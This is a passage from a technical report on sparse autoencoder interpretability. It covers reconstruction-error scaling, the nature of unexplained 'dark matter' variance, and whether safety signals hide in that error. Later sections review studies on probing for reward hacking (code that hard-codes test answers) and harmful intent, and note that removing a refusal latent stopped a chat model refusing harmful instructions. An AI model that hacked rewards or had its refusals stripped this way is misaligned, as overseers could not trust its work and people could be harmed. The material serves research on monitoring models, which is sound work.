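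We can learn very little about model size from this comparison. The errors are raw, so they depend on the scale of each model's activations. The Gemma SAE also has twice as many latents as the other two, and it is about three-quarters of the way through its model, while the others are at the last layer.

Above all, the SAEs differ greatly in sparsity. The paper gives the share of latents active at a time as 0.00026% for Pythia-70M, 0.0039% for GPT-2 and 0.03% for Gemma. Multiplied by the widths, that makes about 20 active latents per token for Gemma, 1.3 for GPT-2 and less than a tenth of one for Pythia. The last figure can't be right for a working SAE, so the percentages may contain a mistake or measure something else. But if their proportions are correct, the Gemma SAE uses around 230 times as many latents per token as the Pythia SAE. The paper attributes the better reconstruction to lower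 sparsity, which depends on how people configured the three SAEs, so the result gives no reason to think that larger models are easier to reconstruct.

*AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) covers more models, eight in all, from Pythia-70M up to two with 14 billion parameters. Its SAE estimates how complex a passage is and uses more active latents for complex ones, within a range of 20 to 320. Every dictionary has 16,384 latents, which makes the comparison between models uneven because the activations have 512 dimensions in the smallest model and 5,120 in the largest. The dictionary is therefore 32 times as wide as the activations in the smallest model and about 3 times as wide in the largest.

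The scores for two Gemma-2 models suggest that the larger is easier to reconstruct. Variance explained is 74.3% for the 2-billion-parameter model and 79% to 83% for the 9-billion-parameter model, depending on the token's position in the passage. But the larger model's SAE also used more active latents, 267 to 290 against an average of 214 for the smaller model's. Another table gives the smaller model a score of 80% with what appear to be the same settings, which would close most of the gap between the two models.

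Yao and colleagues also used a tiny training set, with only the last token of each of 250,000 passages, or about 15 activations per latent. A small shared training set may be good enough for comparing SAE designs within each model, which was their aim, but the results are poor evidence about which models' activations are intrinsically hard to reconstruct.

Content FVU shows the opposite trend when the SAEs share a uniform design, at least for the Pythia models. In Delisle and Tan's nine-model comparison, which used 64 active latents throughout, content FVU rose with each increase in Pythia model size but was nearly the same for the two Gemma-2 models.

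### Why one model might be harder than another

Gao and colleagues thought the reason was that more capable models have more features, and they expected that representing the state of a model like GPT-4 would take very large numbers of them. If so, a larger model needs a wider dictionary because it has more features to represent, and a higher feature count is correct.

A larger model might instead use more features at once. At a token in the middle of a legal argument, it could represent the topic, the grammar, the speaker's intentions and a plan for the next paragraph, while a small model represents only the first two. The larger model would then need more active latents, and extra width would be a poor substitute. Under the GPT-4 law, for example, halving the removable part of the error takes about 71 times the width at 32 active latents and about 23 times at 128.

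Part of the activation may also have no structure that an SAE can learn. Gao and colleagues suggest that unstructured noise would have a scaling exponent close to zero, since a wider dictionary barely reduces the error from it. A larger model with more of this noise would appear harder to reconstruct at every width. We could then infer almost nothing about what the model can do from the number of extra latents needed to reach the target fidelity.

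It is difficult to separate these three causes by looking at reconstruction scores, but Delisle and Tan provide a useful baseline. They rotated each model's activations onto their principal components, set PC1 aside, and kept only the 64 largest coordinates for each token. This method learns no features at all. Here it is beside their standard SAEs, with both evaluated on the same text:

| Subject model | Dimensions | Content missed by 64 principal components | Content missed by SAE |
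|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 21% | 12% |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 30% | 15% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 53% | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 64% | 28% |

The cruder method's error triples from top to bottom, while the SAE's grows about 2.4-fold. The variance in the larger models is spread over more directions, so any description limited to 64 numbers captures less of it.

The baseline also works across families. The nine models rank in almost the same order whether they are sorted by how much the principal components miss or by how much an SAE trained with PC1 removed misses. Only GPT-2 and Pythia-160M swap places (rank correlation 0.98). So for these SAEs, difficulty is almost entirely predictable from how widely each model spreads its variance, without training an SAE.

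This could reflect longer activation vectors, more features active at once, or noise, since all three spread the variance. Vector length can't fully explain it, because Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B have vectors 1.75 times as long as Pythia-1.4B's, yet both methods miss less of their content. Difficulty also doesn't always increase with ability. Qwen-2.5-7B predicts the test text better than Pythia-6.9B, but its content is easier to reconstruct once PC1 is removed.

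The layer can matter more than the model. In the log's table of required latents, moving from the early to the middle layer of the same model multiplies the requirement by 1.75 to 1.9, a larger effect than moving from Pythia-70M to Pythia-410M. Yao and colleagues report an extreme case in T5-small, which has one stack of layers for reading text and another for writing it. At the third layer, variance explained was 97% in the reading stack and 74% in the writing stack. The average cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions was nearly the same in both, at 0.98 and 0.97, so much of the gap may again come from the denominator of variance explained. Yao and colleagues suggest that writing is the more complex task, which may also be true.

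The text used to train an SAE can make a model seem easier to reconstruct than it is. Delisle and Tan used Wikipedia articles for every model. A model that has also learned to write software and hold conversations in forty languages will use only a fraction of its features on Wikipedia, so the SAE needs to cover only those. Using Wikipedia doesn't simplify the SAE's task in this way for a small model with few other abilities. The gap between large and small models might therefore be wider on broader text. However, if an SAE is trained on one kind of text and tested on another, its score falls for reasons unrelated to how many features the model has.

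Undertraining is the best documented of these causes and the easiest to overlook, because using the same number of training tokens for every model seems fair. Wider dictionaries need more tokens, and researchers commonly scale the width with the activation dimension. Delisle and Tan scaled it this way but used 5 million distinct tokens for every model, which comes to about 2,400 per latent for Pythia-70M and 300 per latent for Pythia-6.9B. They repeated the same tokens many times, so the SAEs received plenty of updates but little variety in the data. This may account for some of the rise in content FVU across the Pythia models. It is unlikely to explain most of the rise, because the errors of the principal components increase even faster, and the limited data would hardly affect those.

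The training recipe also affects how hard a given fidelity is to reach. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could stop firing altogether if nothing was done to prevent it. In their 16-million-latent SAE, which used preventive measures, only 7% did. In the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 12 million of the 34 million latents still fired. Reusing a recipe tuned on one model to train SAEs on another could easily create a difference in difficulty that comes from the recipe rather than the models.

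None of the other studies settles whether the GPT-4 result holds more widely, since none of them repeats it with well-trained SAEs.

### How matching can decide the result

Suppose model B is harder to reconstruct than model A, and a researcher wants to compare their safety-feature counts at equal fidelity. B's SAE falls short of the target, so the researcher widens it until the scores match. The wider SAE has more latents, and more of them will relate to safety. B then has the higher count because its SAE is wider, even though matching fidelity was meant to remove the SAE's influence on the comparison.

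An experiment on GPT-2 gives a sense of the size of the effect. Delisle and Tan varied the width and sparsity of their SAEs and recorded how many latents remained alive, taking the median of ten runs:

| SAE | Content FVU | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| Half width, $k = 64$ | 0.176 | 1,530 |
| Standard width, $k = 64$ | 0.149 | 2,864 |
| Double width, $k = 64$ | 0.131 | 4,852 |
| Standard width, $k = 128$ | 0.113 | 2,639 |

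Doubling the width cuts content FVU by 12% and raises the number of live latents by 69%. If 9% of live latents were relevant to safety, the share Li and colleagues found in a Llama dictionary, the number of safety-relevant latents would rise from 258 to 437 even though GPT-2 itself had not changed.

Doubling the number of active latents ($k$) instead cuts content FVU by 24% and the number of live latents by 8%. So improving B's SAE can raise its count or slightly lower it, depending on the method. Gao and colleagues found that simple explanations based on token patterns fit the latents less well when $k$ is higher, which matters because a safety-feature count depends on good descriptions. Raising $k$ would also directly affect a rule that selects latents by how often they fire.

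Longer training doesn't avoid the problem either. When the log's author trained the Pythia SAEs on ten times as many tokens, with the same nominal widths, the number of live latents rose from about 10,000 to 15,500 for the smaller model and from 16,400 to 30,800 for the larger.

If B is harder to reconstruct because it has more features, then B's SAE should be wider, and a fair comparison should find the higher count. But B may instead be harder because its activations are noisier or more spread out, or because the researcher chose an awkward layer. In those cases the extra latents don't show that B has more features, and some will be narrower versions of latents that the smaller dictionary already had. The fidelity score is the same in all these cases, so researchers can't use it to tell them apart.

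Making A's SAE worse until it matches B's gives A the narrower dictionary and has the same defect. The result also depends on the target error. In the earlier illustration with exponents of 0.20 and 0.16, suppose that both models devote the same share of their latents to safety. Matching at a removable error of 0.15 would give the larger model 11 times as many safety-related latents as the smaller one, and matching at 0.10 would give it 18 times as many. If fidelity is harder to reach in larger models, as it was in the GPT-4 family, matching by width at a fixed $k$ will tend to make larger models look more dangerous, whether or not they are.

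## What is in the part an autoencoder leaves unexplained?

Whether a wider SAE counts features more accurately depends on what makes up its reconstruction error. Besides missed features, the error may contain noise, structure that no single latent can represent, or mistakes the SAE itself introduces. Two SAEs with equal error could therefore miss very different numbers of features.

The term "dark matter" seems to have entered the field in July 2024 with a slightly different meaning. Chris Olah of Anthropic used it in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for features that are too rare for any SAE to pick out, which might be most features. One of Anthropic's SAEs had found about 13 million features, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude had also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah reckoned that each neighbourhood had at least a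 hundred such places, which suggested that there were at least a hundred times as many features still to find, all of them rarer.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* later applied the term "dark matter" to unexplained variance, which is now its more common meaning. This can differ from the earlier sense, because even a large number of missing features contributes little variance if each is very rare. For example, 100 million features that are each active on one token in a billion would add only 0.1 active features to the average token, where a typical SAE uses dozens of latents.

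*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), lists two further meanings of "dark matter", both from attempts to trace how a model arrives at an answer. One is the share of the traced influence that passes through reconstruction errors, which was 39% in an 18-layer model. The other covers prompts for which tracing gives no satisfying explanation, about three-quarters of those tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Shi and colleagues warn that these figures can't be converted into one another. This report uses "dark matter" in its more common sense of unexplained variance.

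### Why wider dictionaries may not remove all the error

Gao and colleagues' curves fitted much better with the constant term described earlier, although they had expected the error to fall towards zero as SAEs widened. A language model's loss has a floor because text is partly unpredictable, but an SAE receives the same activation it has to reconstruct.

Gao and colleagues say they don't fully understand the constant, but they suggest noise as an explanation. To see how noise would behave, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions, the same number as GPT-2 small's activations. The error fell with width roughly as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with $n^{-0.26}$ on the real activations. At those rates, making the dictionary a thousand times wider removes 83% of the error on GPT-2 but only 24% of the error on noise. Over the widths that are practical to train, a component that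 shrinks so slowly is hard to tell from a constant.

The same bend appears in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with about 60 active latents. Shi and colleagues give the curve that *Decomposing The Dark Matter* fitted to them as

$$\mathrm{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}.$$

On this curve, a dictionary of about 16,000 latents leaves 31% of the variance unexplained, one of 131,000 leaves 25%, and one of a million leaves 22%. The curve doesn't fall below 18.6% at any width. That floor is an extrapolation, and Shi and colleagues point out that it doesn't follow from the known mathematical limits on recovering overlapping features.

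### Splitting the error with a linear map

If the remaining error consists of missed features, a linear map, which multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, should be able to predict that error. Suppose the toy SAE from the beginning had no latent for legal documents. Its reconstruction would always lack the activation's third coordinate, and a matrix that copies out that coordinate would predict this part of the error exactly.

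However, a linear map cannot always predict the errors that come from choosing the wrong latents. With all four latents and $k = 2$, the toy SAE reconstructs both (2, 0, 4) and (0, 2, 4) perfectly. At their midpoint, (1, 1, 4), latent 4 scores 1.4 and displaces latents 1 and 2, which score 1 each, leaving an error of (0.16, −0.12, 0). A linear map that correctly predicts zero error for the first two activations must also predict zero error at their midpoint, so it is wrong about the third.

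*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* used this difference to split the errors of 329 public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The steps were:

1. Collect activations from 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each, and drop the early tokens. This leaves about 247,000.
2. On 150,000 of them, find the matrix $B$ that brings $Bx$ as close as possible to the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$. (The fit also includes a constant vector, left out here.)
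3. On the other 97,000, call $Bx$ the linear error, and call what remains, $x - \hat{x} - Bx$, the nonlinear error.
4. Divide the mean squared nonlinear error by the variance of the activations:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x} - Bx\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}.$$

The study also tested how well a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates could predict the squared length of the error. It reports that this sum accounted for 70% to 95% of the variance, although its layer-by-layer results show lower figures in the first few and last few layers. Beyond the earliest layers, simpler predictors such as the token's identity, the activation's length or the model's loss did much worse.

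The error vector itself was harder to predict. The linear map accounted for between 15% and 72% of its variance, and the share was lower for SAEs with wider dictionaries or more active latents. The map did more than correct the SAEs' tendency to make reconstructions too short, by about 10% in Gemma Scope. If that were all it did, the predicted error would point almost the same way as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was about 0.5.

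The study's summary of these results is that about half of the error is linear. Shi and colleagues note that the percentages are unweighted averages over coordinates, so they are not quite shares of the total error.

How the nonlinear part changed with dictionary width matters more for the scaling question. In the middle layers with the most SAEs available, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant with width at a fixed number of active latents, and fell when more latents were active. The linear part shrank as dictionaries widened, and this also held token by token in the sample the study examined. In four other layers, nonlinear FVU fell somewhat with width, though there were fewer SAEs to compare.

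If the nonlinear error stays flat at widths that nobody has trained, the error on the fitted curve for layer 20 has three parts. The error above the floor comes from features that a wider SAE would learn. The error below the floor is the nonlinear error plus some linear error that remains at any width. For the SAE with 16,000 latents, the linear and nonlinear errors were about equal, so its 31% error splits into roughly 12 or 13 percentage points from features not yet learned, 3 points of persistent linear error and 15 or 16 points of nonlinear error. At a million latents, the nonlinear error would make up about 70% of the total. These figures are rough because they depend on the extrapolated floor, but they suggest that the make-up of the error changes a good deal with width.

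Wider SAEs also have high error on the same tokens as narrower ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error on that token well, so most of whatever makes some text hard to reconstruct persists in wider SAEs.

### Do the linear and nonlinear parts really differ?

A split into two parts is always possible, even if it is meaningless, so *Decomposing The Dark Matter* looked for differences between the parts in three ways.

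The first test measured how well a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates predicts its squared length. The prediction can be exact if the vector is a sum of features at right angles to each other, each either off or on at a fixed strength. For example, with features of strength 3 and 1 along two axes, weights of 3 and 1 give 9 + 1 = 10 when both are on, 9 when only the first is, and 1 when only the second is. With real features, the prediction is only approximate. It was almost perfect for whole activations, less accurate for the linear error, and notably worse for the nonlinear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer ordinary features.

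Two new SAEs were then trained on the error that a 16,000-latent SAE had left at layer 20, one on the linear part and one on the nonlinear part. The first had an FVU of 0.54 and the second 0.59. Llama 3.1 70B then described 1,000 latents from each new SAE and used the descriptions to predict where the latents would be active. Its predictions were about 5 percentage points better for latents from the linear part.

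These differences are in the expected direction but small. An SAE could still explain 41% of the supposedly featureless part, and its latents were nearly as easy to describe. The description test is also not very sensitive. Shi and colleagues found that SAEs with decoder directions frozen at random scored 0.87 on a similar test, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Both new SAEs also came from the errors of one original SAE, so we can't tell how much a 5-point gap would vary.

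Finally, the study compared how the two parts affect the model's predictions. When it added either part back to the reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the loss recovered roughly in proportion to the part's size, perhaps slightly more for the linear one. The nonlinear error therefore affects predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it would be a mistake to ignore it.

The study also tested a way to shrink the nonlinear part. It kept each SAE's decoder but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that picks latents for each activation one at a time, according to how much they improve the reconstruction. With the same number of active latents, total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but nonlinear FVU barely changed. Poor selection of latents by the encoder therefore seems to explain little of the nonlinear part.

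The second attempt used SAEs elsewhere in the model. Since each layer only adds to the residual stream, reconstructions of the previous layer's stream and of the latest additions might contain what the layer-20 SAE missed. They predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total. (The layer-20 reconstruction itself predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this is partly circular, because the nonlinear error is calculated from that reconstruction.)

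### Where the error might come from

*Decomposing The Dark Matter* proposes that the error is a sum of three things:

$$x - \hat{x} = \text{features not yet learned} + \text{dense part} + \text{error introduced by the SAE}.$$

The dense part is anything in the activation that isn't a sparse sum of directions. It could be noise or structure with a more complicated shape. Such structure has its own row below because it affects feature counts differently.

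| What the error consists of | As the dictionary widens | Can a linear map predict it? | Consequence for a feature count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare features | It shrinks, very slowly if they are very rare | Mostly | The count is too low |
| Curved or multidimensional features | It shrinks as more latents cover each one | Only a little, once latents cover the feature coarsely | One feature may count many times |
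| Noise | It barely shrinks | If the noise has directions to itself | No features are missing |
| Mistakes by the SAE | It may not shrink at all | Mostly not | No features are missing, but some latents may be misleading |

The fall in linear error with width is good evidence for rare features. Shi and colleagues also describe an artificial test in which SAEs missed most features despite a modest amount of error. It used vectors built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some much more frequent than others, and SAEs with 3,200 latents. Two common SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Other designs recovered up to 43%, and real features, unlike those in the test, are not random directions. Still, the unexplained 29% of the variance was a poor indicator of how many features were missing,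 and the SAEs evidently reconstructed much of the other 71% without finding the right directions.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines curved structure in activations. Some concepts vary continuously, and in Llama-3.1-8B the activations for days of the week, colours, temperatures and years lie along smooth curves or surfaces. The model appears to use these shapes. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved activations from the typical point for one value of a concept to the typical point for another, the model's predictions also changed smoothly.

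An SAE can use only straight directions to reconstruct a feature. Suppose the feature is a point on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE covers the circle with evenly spaced latents, one active at a time. The average squared error is 5% of the variance with eight latents and 1.3% with sixteen. In the eight-latent case, a linear map can predict only about a twentieth of the error, because the error changes direction abruptly whenever the active latent changes. But an SAE with two latents active at a time could in principle reproduce every point on the circle exactly, so curvature alone doesn't impose a minimum error, as Shi and colleagues also stress.

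*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs on such a circle and found that covering it with more latents could slightly lower their training loss. Bhalla and colleagues saw something similar in Llama, where they trained SAEs of five designs on 500 million tokens. The variance explained along each concept's shape kept rising with the number of latents used, well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupies. For the years, most of the SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

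This is a better explanation of why one concept can yield many latents than of dark matter. Bhalla and colleagues examined only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, and they mainly describe how those SAEs break up the shapes they do reconstruct. If features are curved, nonlinear error should also shrink as the SAE gets wider, but in the two middle layers it stayed flat. That isn't decisive, since a wider SAE may use its extra latents elsewhere.

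Noise and the SAE's own mistakes are harder to separate. *Decomposing The Dark Matter* tested its method on artificial activations, using an SAE's reconstructions in place of real activations. It hid some latents to imitate unlearned features, added noise to the activations to imitate a dense part, and added noise to the output to imitate the SAE's mistakes. The method's estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for the mistakes.

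On this evidence, the study attributes the nonlinear error mostly to the SAE and the persistent linear error to the dense part. However, the method assumes that an SAE's own mistakes are not linearly predictable, and if some of them are, it overestimates the dense part. The method also failed on another set of artificial activations, made from random directions instead of an SAE's latents. The gradient pursuit result makes the conclusion about nonlinear error a little less clear. If the mistakes are the SAE's and a better choice of latents doesn't fix them, they must come from the decoder's directions or from the limits of what a sparse sum of directions can express. That makes it harder to distinguish a mistake by the SAE from a feature whose shape doesn't suit a sparse sum.

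### What errors do in one circuit

Researchers can also test what the errors do by removing them while a model performs a task. Here, a circuit is a set of linked latents in different layers that together produce some behaviour. Because latents never account for everything, circuits usually include each layer's reconstruction error as an extra, unlabelled component. Shi and colleagues review earlier work in which removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted such circuits, while removing those in attention and feed-forward blocks did less harm.

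Later experiments on Gemma-2-2B examined one task in more detail, which was to continue phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate" with a verb that agrees with "girls". A score of 1 meant that the model favoured the right verb as strongly as the intact model did, and 0 meant that it did no better than with everything in the circuit replaced by its average. The score is erratic when the intact model favours neither verb clearly, so the experimenters kept only the 16,433 of about 50,500 prompts on which it clearly favoured the right one.

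They then replaced the residual-stream errors at the last token with their averages in every layer except the final two, and the score dropped to 0.13. When they also reset the 25 most important latents in each of layers 18 and 19 to their normal values, the score rose to about 0.75 to 0.85, depending on the details. One of the latents in layer 18 responds to plural subjects. So the errors in earlier layers apparently helped the model compute something that appears in the latents only in later layers. The errors in layers 11 to 18 mattered most, and replacing those alone reduced the score to about 0.3.

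The experimenters suspected that the errors contain partly formed features, which the model builds over several layers and an SAE on a single layer can't detect. They also considered that the errors might contain ordinary features the SAEs had missed, though it would be odd for a dozen SAEs in a row to miss something as common as verb agreement. Removing parts of the model is a noisy way to decide between these explanations, because other parts can compensate.

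Probing gave a weaker result. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from a vector, such as whether a statement about a city was true or which of two people had made it. At first, probes trained on the errors were more accurate than probes trained on the reconstructions or the full activations. With a better training method, all of the probes improved, and those trained on the full activations were the most accurate. The errors did contain readable information about the statements, but there was no sign that they were an especially good source of it.

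In the online discussion of these results, a commenter offered a more mundane explanation for the circuit experiment. Later layers are adapted to activations in the usual range. If the nonlinear error is only an artifact of the SAE, removing it may push activations outside that range, and the later layers would fail even though no information about the subject had been lost.

One of the experimenters replied that this doesn't fit another result. When they took the error from a prompt with a singular subject and put it into a prompt with a plural one, or the reverse, the model shifted towards the other verb. An error that only kept activations in range shouldn't push the model towards either verb. The commenter agreed that this made the range explanation much weaker, but noted that both effects could be present, which seems right. The information could be in the linear part of the error, the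 nonlinear part or both. Removing each part separately would help to show which, but the experimenters had not tried that. The loss results from *Decomposing The Dark Matter* don't distinguish between the two explanations, because adding an error back would lower the loss under either one.

### Equal amounts of different errors

Suppose two SAEs each leave 20% of the variance unexplained, and a linear map can predict 15% of the error in one and 70% in the other, both within the range that *Decomposing The Dark Matter* found. The linear error is then about 3% of the variance for the first SAE and 14% for the second. If linear error consists mostly of features not yet learned, the second SAE is missing far more features, so its feature count falls further short of the total.

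Such pairs may be common. Nonlinear error falls as more latents are active, and linear error falls as the dictionary widens. So when a narrow SAE with many active latents has the same total error as a wide one with few, the narrow one will tend to have more linear error. The two closely matched Gemma Scope dictionaries mentioned at the start fit this description, so the narrower one has probably missed more features that a wider SAE would find.

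The training text also changes the mix of linear and nonlinear error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the split on Gemma-2-9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. Their errors were smaller than Gemma Scope's, but a larger share of the error was nonlinear, presumably because these SAEs had used their latents for the medical features that a general SAE leaves out. So on clinical text, an SAE with a larger error could be easier to improve than one with a smaller error.

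This evidence comes from only three models. The original study covered two from the Gemma 2 family and one Llama model, and the clinical SAEs reuse one of them. Delisle and Tan did not divide the errors in their nine models into linear and nonlinear parts. For Qwen, nonlinear FVU would be misleadingly small because its denominator includes the variance along PC1. The linear share of the error avoids this problem because the variance of the activations cancels out.

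## Could safety-relevant computation be missed because it lies in the reconstruction error?

Safety-relevant computation could be missed this way, and neither measure of fidelity would be likely to show it. Suppose a model has a direction that is active on 1 token in 10,000 and carries 5% of an average token's variance when active. It accounts for 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005 of the total variance, or 0.0005%, so missing it completely would raise an SAE's FVU by only that much. Suppose also that losing the direction raises the model's loss by 2 nats on each of those tokens, enough to cut the probability of the right token from 50% to 7%. The average loss would rise by 2 × 0.0001 = 0.0002 nats. The smallest increase in loss from splicing in an SAE in the nine-model comparison was 400 times as large.

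Such omissions are noticeable only when there are many of them. An SAE would have to miss 2,000 directions of this kind to raise its FVU by one percentage point, or 50 to raise the model's loss by 0.01 nats when its reconstruction is spliced in. The test text must also contain tokens on which the missed directions are active. Delisle and Tan measured the loss from splicing on about 18,000 predictions. A direction this rare would be active on fewer than two of those tokens on average, with about a one-in-six chance of being active on none.

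Rarity hurts SAEs, at least in artificial tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the test with 3,200 known directions described in the previous section. A TopK SAE found 99.9% of the directions when all were equally frequent, but only 43% when some were much more frequent than others. SAEs can also miss directions that aren't rare. Three other designs explained about 67% of the variance in the equal-frequency version but found almost none of the directions, and one of them recovered only 3.

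### Present, used, and carried by no latent

The worry about the error combines three claims, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for all of them.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The error contains information about a behaviour | A classifier that reads only the error can detect the behaviour in new examples |
| The model uses that information | The behaviour changes when researchers alter the error and leave the reconstruction alone |
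| No latent carries the information as well | A search of the latents finds nothing comparable |

A count of latents misses something that matters only if the reconstruction error contains safety-relevant information, the model uses that information, and no latent also carries it. If the model doesn't use the information, the count omits a fact about the activations but nothing about the model's behaviour. If a latent carries the same information, the count already includes it, although switching off that latent in an experiment may understate how much the model relies on the concept.

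A count of latents can also miss information that is not in the error, if a combination of latents carries it, as in the earlier example of New York City. A missing latent therefore does not prove that the information is in the error.

### Safety signals that reconstructions lose

The largest reported loss concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task properly. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a published probe for Qwen3-8B and applied it to correct code and to code that passes the visible tests by hard-coding their answers. The probe consists of a direction $w$, and its score for an activation is $w\cdot x$. Since the activation is the sum of the reconstruction and the error $e$, the score splits exactly:

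$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\hat{x} + w\cdot e.$$

With a Qwen-Scope SAE at layer 20, the probe's margin was 3.84, of which 1.00 (26%) came from the reconstruction and 2.84 (74%) from the error.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed the 50 latents that a fitted selection rule ranked as most important to the probe's score. This changed the probe's classification of 32.7% of examples when its input was the reconstruction, but only 2.1% when its input was the full activation. Anyone who studied only the reconstructions would have concluded that the probe relied on these latents.

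This is good evidence that the error can hold most of the information one probe uses, but it is weaker evidence for the other two claims. The probe learned its direction from full activations, and a new probe trained on the reconstructions might have found another direction that worked nearly as well. The margin also measures the size of the probe's score, not how well the score separates honest code from hacked code. The interventions tested which information the probe's score depended on, but didn't test whether Qwen3-8B used the same information to write the code.

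*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, presented at ICML 2026, trains separate detectors on the reconstruction and the error to identify whether a given document was used to fine-tune the model, which matters for privacy. In experiments on Pythia models, the reconstructions lost some of the signal used for detection, and detectors recovered much of it from the errors. The errors also gave better detection than the reconstructions in ten combinations of model and SAE, from six architecture families. Differences in activation length, document length and vocabulary did not explain the pattern.

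A quirk of one dictionary is unlikely to explain a result this broad. The result is also expected from the arithmetic above, since an SAE gains almost nothing by devoting a latent to one document. But having seen a document before is not a behaviour, so the result is only weak evidence about deception.

### The same score with and without a refusal latent

Refusal is closer to what people want to count. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Both had 32,768 latents and the same settings, and each was trained on 400 million tokens. One was trained on the Pile, which is largely web text, and the other on real conversations with chatbots.

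| Training text | Test text | Active latents | Variance explained | Splice cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Web | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| Web | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |
| Chat | Web | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |

When each SAE is scored on the kind of text it was trained on, the two differ in variance explained by at most half a percentage point and have similar sparsity. But only the chat SAE has a latent that clearly represents refusal.

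Kissane and colleagues computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. They tried to rebuild this direction from a few latents of each SAE, and needed more than 32 latents from the web SAE to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE. That chat latent was active mostly at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refuses. Removing its direction throughout the model prevented refusals of harmful instructions slightly more reliably than removing the refusal direction itself. The closest latent in the web SAE responded more generally to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and removing it was less effective.

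The web SAE's reconstructions preserved the refusal direction less faithfully than the chat SAE's did, so part of the refusal signal ended up in the web SAE's error. The rest was spread across many latents, and a count of refusal latents would miss both parts.

A matching test on chat text would have shown the 5.7-percentage-point difference in variance explained. Loss recovered differed by only 1.1 points on the same text (96.2% and 95.1%), so a researcher using that measure might have accepted the pair.

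Kissane and colleagues also trained SAEs on the base version of the model, before chat training. The base-model SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on web text. The training text mattered more than the version of the model. They trained only one SAE for each combination, all with an older design and on a very small model, so the effect sizes may not carry over.

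### Harmful intent in a larger model

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some of them disguised with jailbreaks, and tested them on prompts with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training set. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

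Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An ordinary probe on the full activations scored 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower, so it misranked about one pair in twenty, compared with one in a thousand for the ordinary probe. Further training of the SAE on chat data reduced the gap only to 0.039.

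On new prompts of the familiar kind, using the reconstructions lowered the probe's score by only 0.0018. The drop was about 27 times as large under unfamiliar conditions, where a safety test matters most. Testing only on familiar prompts would have made it seem that the SAE preserved everything relevant.

Even so, most of the information about harmful intent survived reconstruction. The probe's performance dropped more when it could read only a few latents. The best single latent could not fit the training prompts. About twenty latents could, but they did worse on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, that the SAE may lack some of the necessary concepts, or that it may represent misleading patterns in the training prompts just as well as it represents the real signal. They say it is hard to distinguish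 these explanations using the data, and only a missing concept would place the problem in the reconstruction error.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple methods without SAEs could match SAE probes. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. If so, raising the fidelity of both SAEs in a comparison wouldn't necessarily make them better at representing harmful intent.

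### Safety signals that latents do carry

SAEs look better in the main experiment by Tiwari and colleagues than in their reward-hacking test. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded whether it said "True" or "False". A direction at layer 20 separates true from false statements almost perfectly. Removing this direction from the activations changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements.

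They then removed 16 of the 16,384 latents in a Gemma Scope SAE instead of the truth direction. They chose latents that aligned with the truth direction and whose activation strongly affected the answer. Removing these changed 12.1% of answers, two-thirds as many as removing the whole direction, while removing 16 random latents changed 0.7%. Removing another 16, chosen by how much each contributed to the probe's score on real examples, changed 17.6%, almost as many as removing the whole direction.

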